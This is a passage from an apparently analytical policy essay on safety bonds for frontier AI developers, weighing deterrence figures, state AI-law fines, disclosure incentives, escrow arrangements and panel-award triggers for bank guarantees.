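Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so a $1 billion guarantee would have been 22% of a year's revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was running at about $46 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and $1 billion was about 2% of that. A sum that looked severe when the parties signed could therefore seem minor before a two-year bond expired. The agreement could require the developer to increase the guarantee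 every year in line with revenue, much as waste-site operators increase theirs in line with costs.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. That loss does not show that Anthropic would be unable to reimburse a bank, because most of it came from accounting charges that followed a rise in the company's own valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, although it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on data centers through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws might not find a bank willing to issue a $1 billion guarantee, which would equal about two years of its revenue.

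The more useful comparison is with what a breach is worth. Suppose a filter adds 5% to the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving them in the first half of 2026, so at that rate a year without the filter would save

0.05 × 2 × $2.38 billion = $238 million.

Even the loosely worded audit trigger would be just enough to deter that. If releasing a new model a month early added 10% to that month's revenue, the gain would be about $383 million. Only the better certificate would deter an early release, by a margin of $2 million.

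Some gains are far beyond the reach of such a bond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If a developer believed that a broken promise would bring it $10 billion, the bond would have to exceed

$10 billion ÷ 0.385 ≈ $26 billion.

Another approach is to base the bond on the danger a breach creates. Polinsky and Shavell's basic formula sets a fine at the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. A safety bond penalizes the dangerous act whether or not harm follows, so the formula should use the expected harm. If running a model without a safeguard for a month created a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $100 million. With *s* − *f* at 0.385, a bond of about $260 million would make the developer bear that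 amount. A penalty payable only after the disaster would have to be at least $100 billion, more than most developers could pay. Polinsky and Shavell note that penalizing the act suits parties with limited assets, but that the act's expected harm can be hard to calculate. Nobody knows whether the one-in-1,000 chance assumed here is even roughly right.

State fines are far smaller than any of these figures. California's $1 million maximum equaled about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter pace. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois copies New York's limits, which reach $3 million for repeat violations. Even if every violation led to a fine, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to the company.

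California's legislators had considered larger sums. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047, an earlier bill vetoed by Governor Newsom, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for repeat offenses. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 1047's penalties would have applied only if the model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, whereas the bond could pay after a harmless lapse.

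### A reason to say less

The model assumed that the developer cannot change *s* and *f*, but it writes many of the documents that people would use to find a breach. Suppose that thinner reports and fewer internal records reduced the auditor's chance of detecting a breach from 50% to 30%. With the better certificate, *s* would fall to

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243,

and a developer that broke its promise would expect to lose $162 million less. Even a developer that kept its promise might benefit. If vaguer documents gave an auditor less to misread and reduced *f* from 2% to 1%, the developer would save $10 million.

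California's law leaves room for this. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures, and it encourages but does not require them to match the industry's best practice. The analysis adds that model cards already vary widely in depth, which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. Developers would probably cut voluntary details first, such as the results of a test that no law required.

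This objection is strongest when the bond depends on what the developer publishes. It is weaker when an auditor has a contractual right to the system logs, because the developer can't hide those logs by shortening a public report. But no contract can list every useful record, and employees who know that $1 billion is at stake may stop writing down their doubts.

The parties could offset some of this by charging less for a confession. With the better certificate, a developer that hides a breach expects to lose 0.405 × $1 billion = $405 million. If it could instead admit the breach within five days and pay $400 million, it would do slightly better by confessing, while a developer planning a breach would still face almost the same expected penalty. The trust would present the signed admission with a demand for the smaller sum. But the discount has to match the real chance of payment, because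 a developer that knew the auditor was missing most breaches would keep quiet.

### Paper compliance

A bond gives a developer a financial reason to avoid the certificate described in the guarantee, but the developer can do that without becoming safer. For example, it might move researchers away from a risk that the bond does not cover to make sure that a listed filter is never off for 24 hours. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. At an AI company, these precautions might be duplicate logs and legal reviews that do little to improve the safeguards.

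Outsiders might also think the bond covers more than it does. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was talking about which models the bill covered, but a $1 billion bond that secures only three filters could mislead people similarly. The trust should at least publish how many safeguards the bond secures and what kinds of risk it leaves out.

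The harm from paper compliance depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. The bond improves safety if the developer would have neglected the filter, even if some of the work is for show, but it diverts staff from better work if the safety team was already choosing its priorities well. Nobody knows which case is more common, so the few safeguards in a first bond should be ones that almost everyone agrees are worth running.

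A lump sum creates a related problem. Once a filter has been off long enough to trigger payment, the developer has nothing more to lose by leaving it off. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence. The parties could restore it by making $200 million payable for a lapse of more than a day and the full $1 billion for a lapse of more than 30 days. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that lower penalties for lesser offenses may fail to deter those offenses. Here the bond would deter a one-day lapse only if the gain were below

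$200 million × 0.385 = $77 million.

After a smaller payment, the bank may also decide not to extend the letter of credit. EPA suggests that regulators consider drawing the whole amount for this reason. A developer that paid $200 million for a short lapse might therefore have no bond by the following year, unless the agreement required it to restore the full amount.

### Paying into escrow

Most wrongful payments in the model come from auditors' mistakes that nobody corrects. One hybrid keeps the fast trigger but sends the $1 billion to an escrow agent, who holds it until an adjudicator rules on the auditor's finding, much as AI Frontiers suggests for catastrophe bonds.

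Suppose the adjudicator upholds 80% of correct findings and 10% of mistaken ones. Leaving aside the cost of having the money locked up, the bond deters gains below

$1 billion × (0.405 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 0.1) = $322 million.

This is less than the $385 million for immediate and final payment, because some developers that broke their promises get their money back. In return, the chance that a developer loses $1 billion for good after keeping its promise falls from 2% to 0.2%. If ten of 100 developers broke their promises, only about 5% of final payments would be wrong, compared with 31% before. (A developer's right to sue for a wrongful payment would narrow this difference, but the escrow agent would still have the money when the developer won.)

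Escrow also removes the developer's reason to drag out the case. If $1 billion earned 4% in escrow for three years instead of 10% in the business, a developer that got it all back would still lose about $155 million in present value. That is a heavy cost for a company that did nothing wrong, so the agreement should set a deadline for the adjudicator.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an escrow system for jobs that AI agents do for customers. The customer's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms the result. If the agent needs access to the customer's money, an underwriter can promise to cover specified failures and may require collateral from the company providing the agent. A signed agreement for each job sets out how to judge success and the deadlines for claims and disputes.

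A safety bond could borrow those deadlines. For example, the developer might have 30 days to contest a certificate before the escrow agent releases the money to the charity. The rest of the system is harder to copy, because an evaluator can inspect a finished tax return, but a promise to keep safeguards running for two years produces no single result to inspect. Hua and colleagues have tested their system only in a simulation.

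### Paying on an adjudicator's award

The other hybrid leaves the money with the developer until somebody has ruled on the breach, and makes the written ruling the document that triggers payment. The law firm Erdem & Erdem explains that, under Article 15(a) of URDG 758, the documents a guarantee requires can include a judgment, an arbitral award or a dispute board's decision. A dispute board is a panel that gives the first ruling on disputes under some international construction contracts. The previous edition of the ICC's rules named judgments and arbitral awards, and critics complained that it left out newer procedures such as a decision by an expert.

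A developer and a trust could appoint a panel at the start, perhaps two engineers and a lawyer, and give it six months to decide any dispute. If the panel were as accurate as the tribunal in the earlier example, the bond would deter gains below

$1 billion × (0.4 − 0.01) ÷ 1.10^0.5 ≈ $372 million.

This is far above the $293 million for a three-year case and close to the $385 million for the better audit trigger. It also has half the chance of a wrongful payment. A hurried panel might make more mistakes, but even if *s* fell to 0.35 and *f* rose to 0.02, the figure would be about $315 million.

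The bank also has to pay on the award without hearing the developer's defenses again, an advantage that an ordinary surety bond may not give the trust. But the trust has to prove its case first, so the agreement should let the panel treat missing logs as evidence of a breach.

If the guarantee requires a "final" award, the bank cannot tell from the award alone whether a court might still overturn it. A safer guarantee would require "a decision signed by the panel" and state that the bank pays even if someone has challenged the decision. The developer might also try to delay the decision until the guarantee expired, so the panel, like the auditor, should be able to extend the guarantee with a signed notice.

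Escrow seems the better choice if the trust expects the developer to stall, because under escrow every month of delay costs the developer money. The award is better if the developer could not safely hand over $1 billion on one auditor's certificate, provided the panel can decide within months. A missing safety report probably needs neither, because the facts are usually simple, the sum can be small, and a panel of engineers could easily cost more than the mistakes it prevented.
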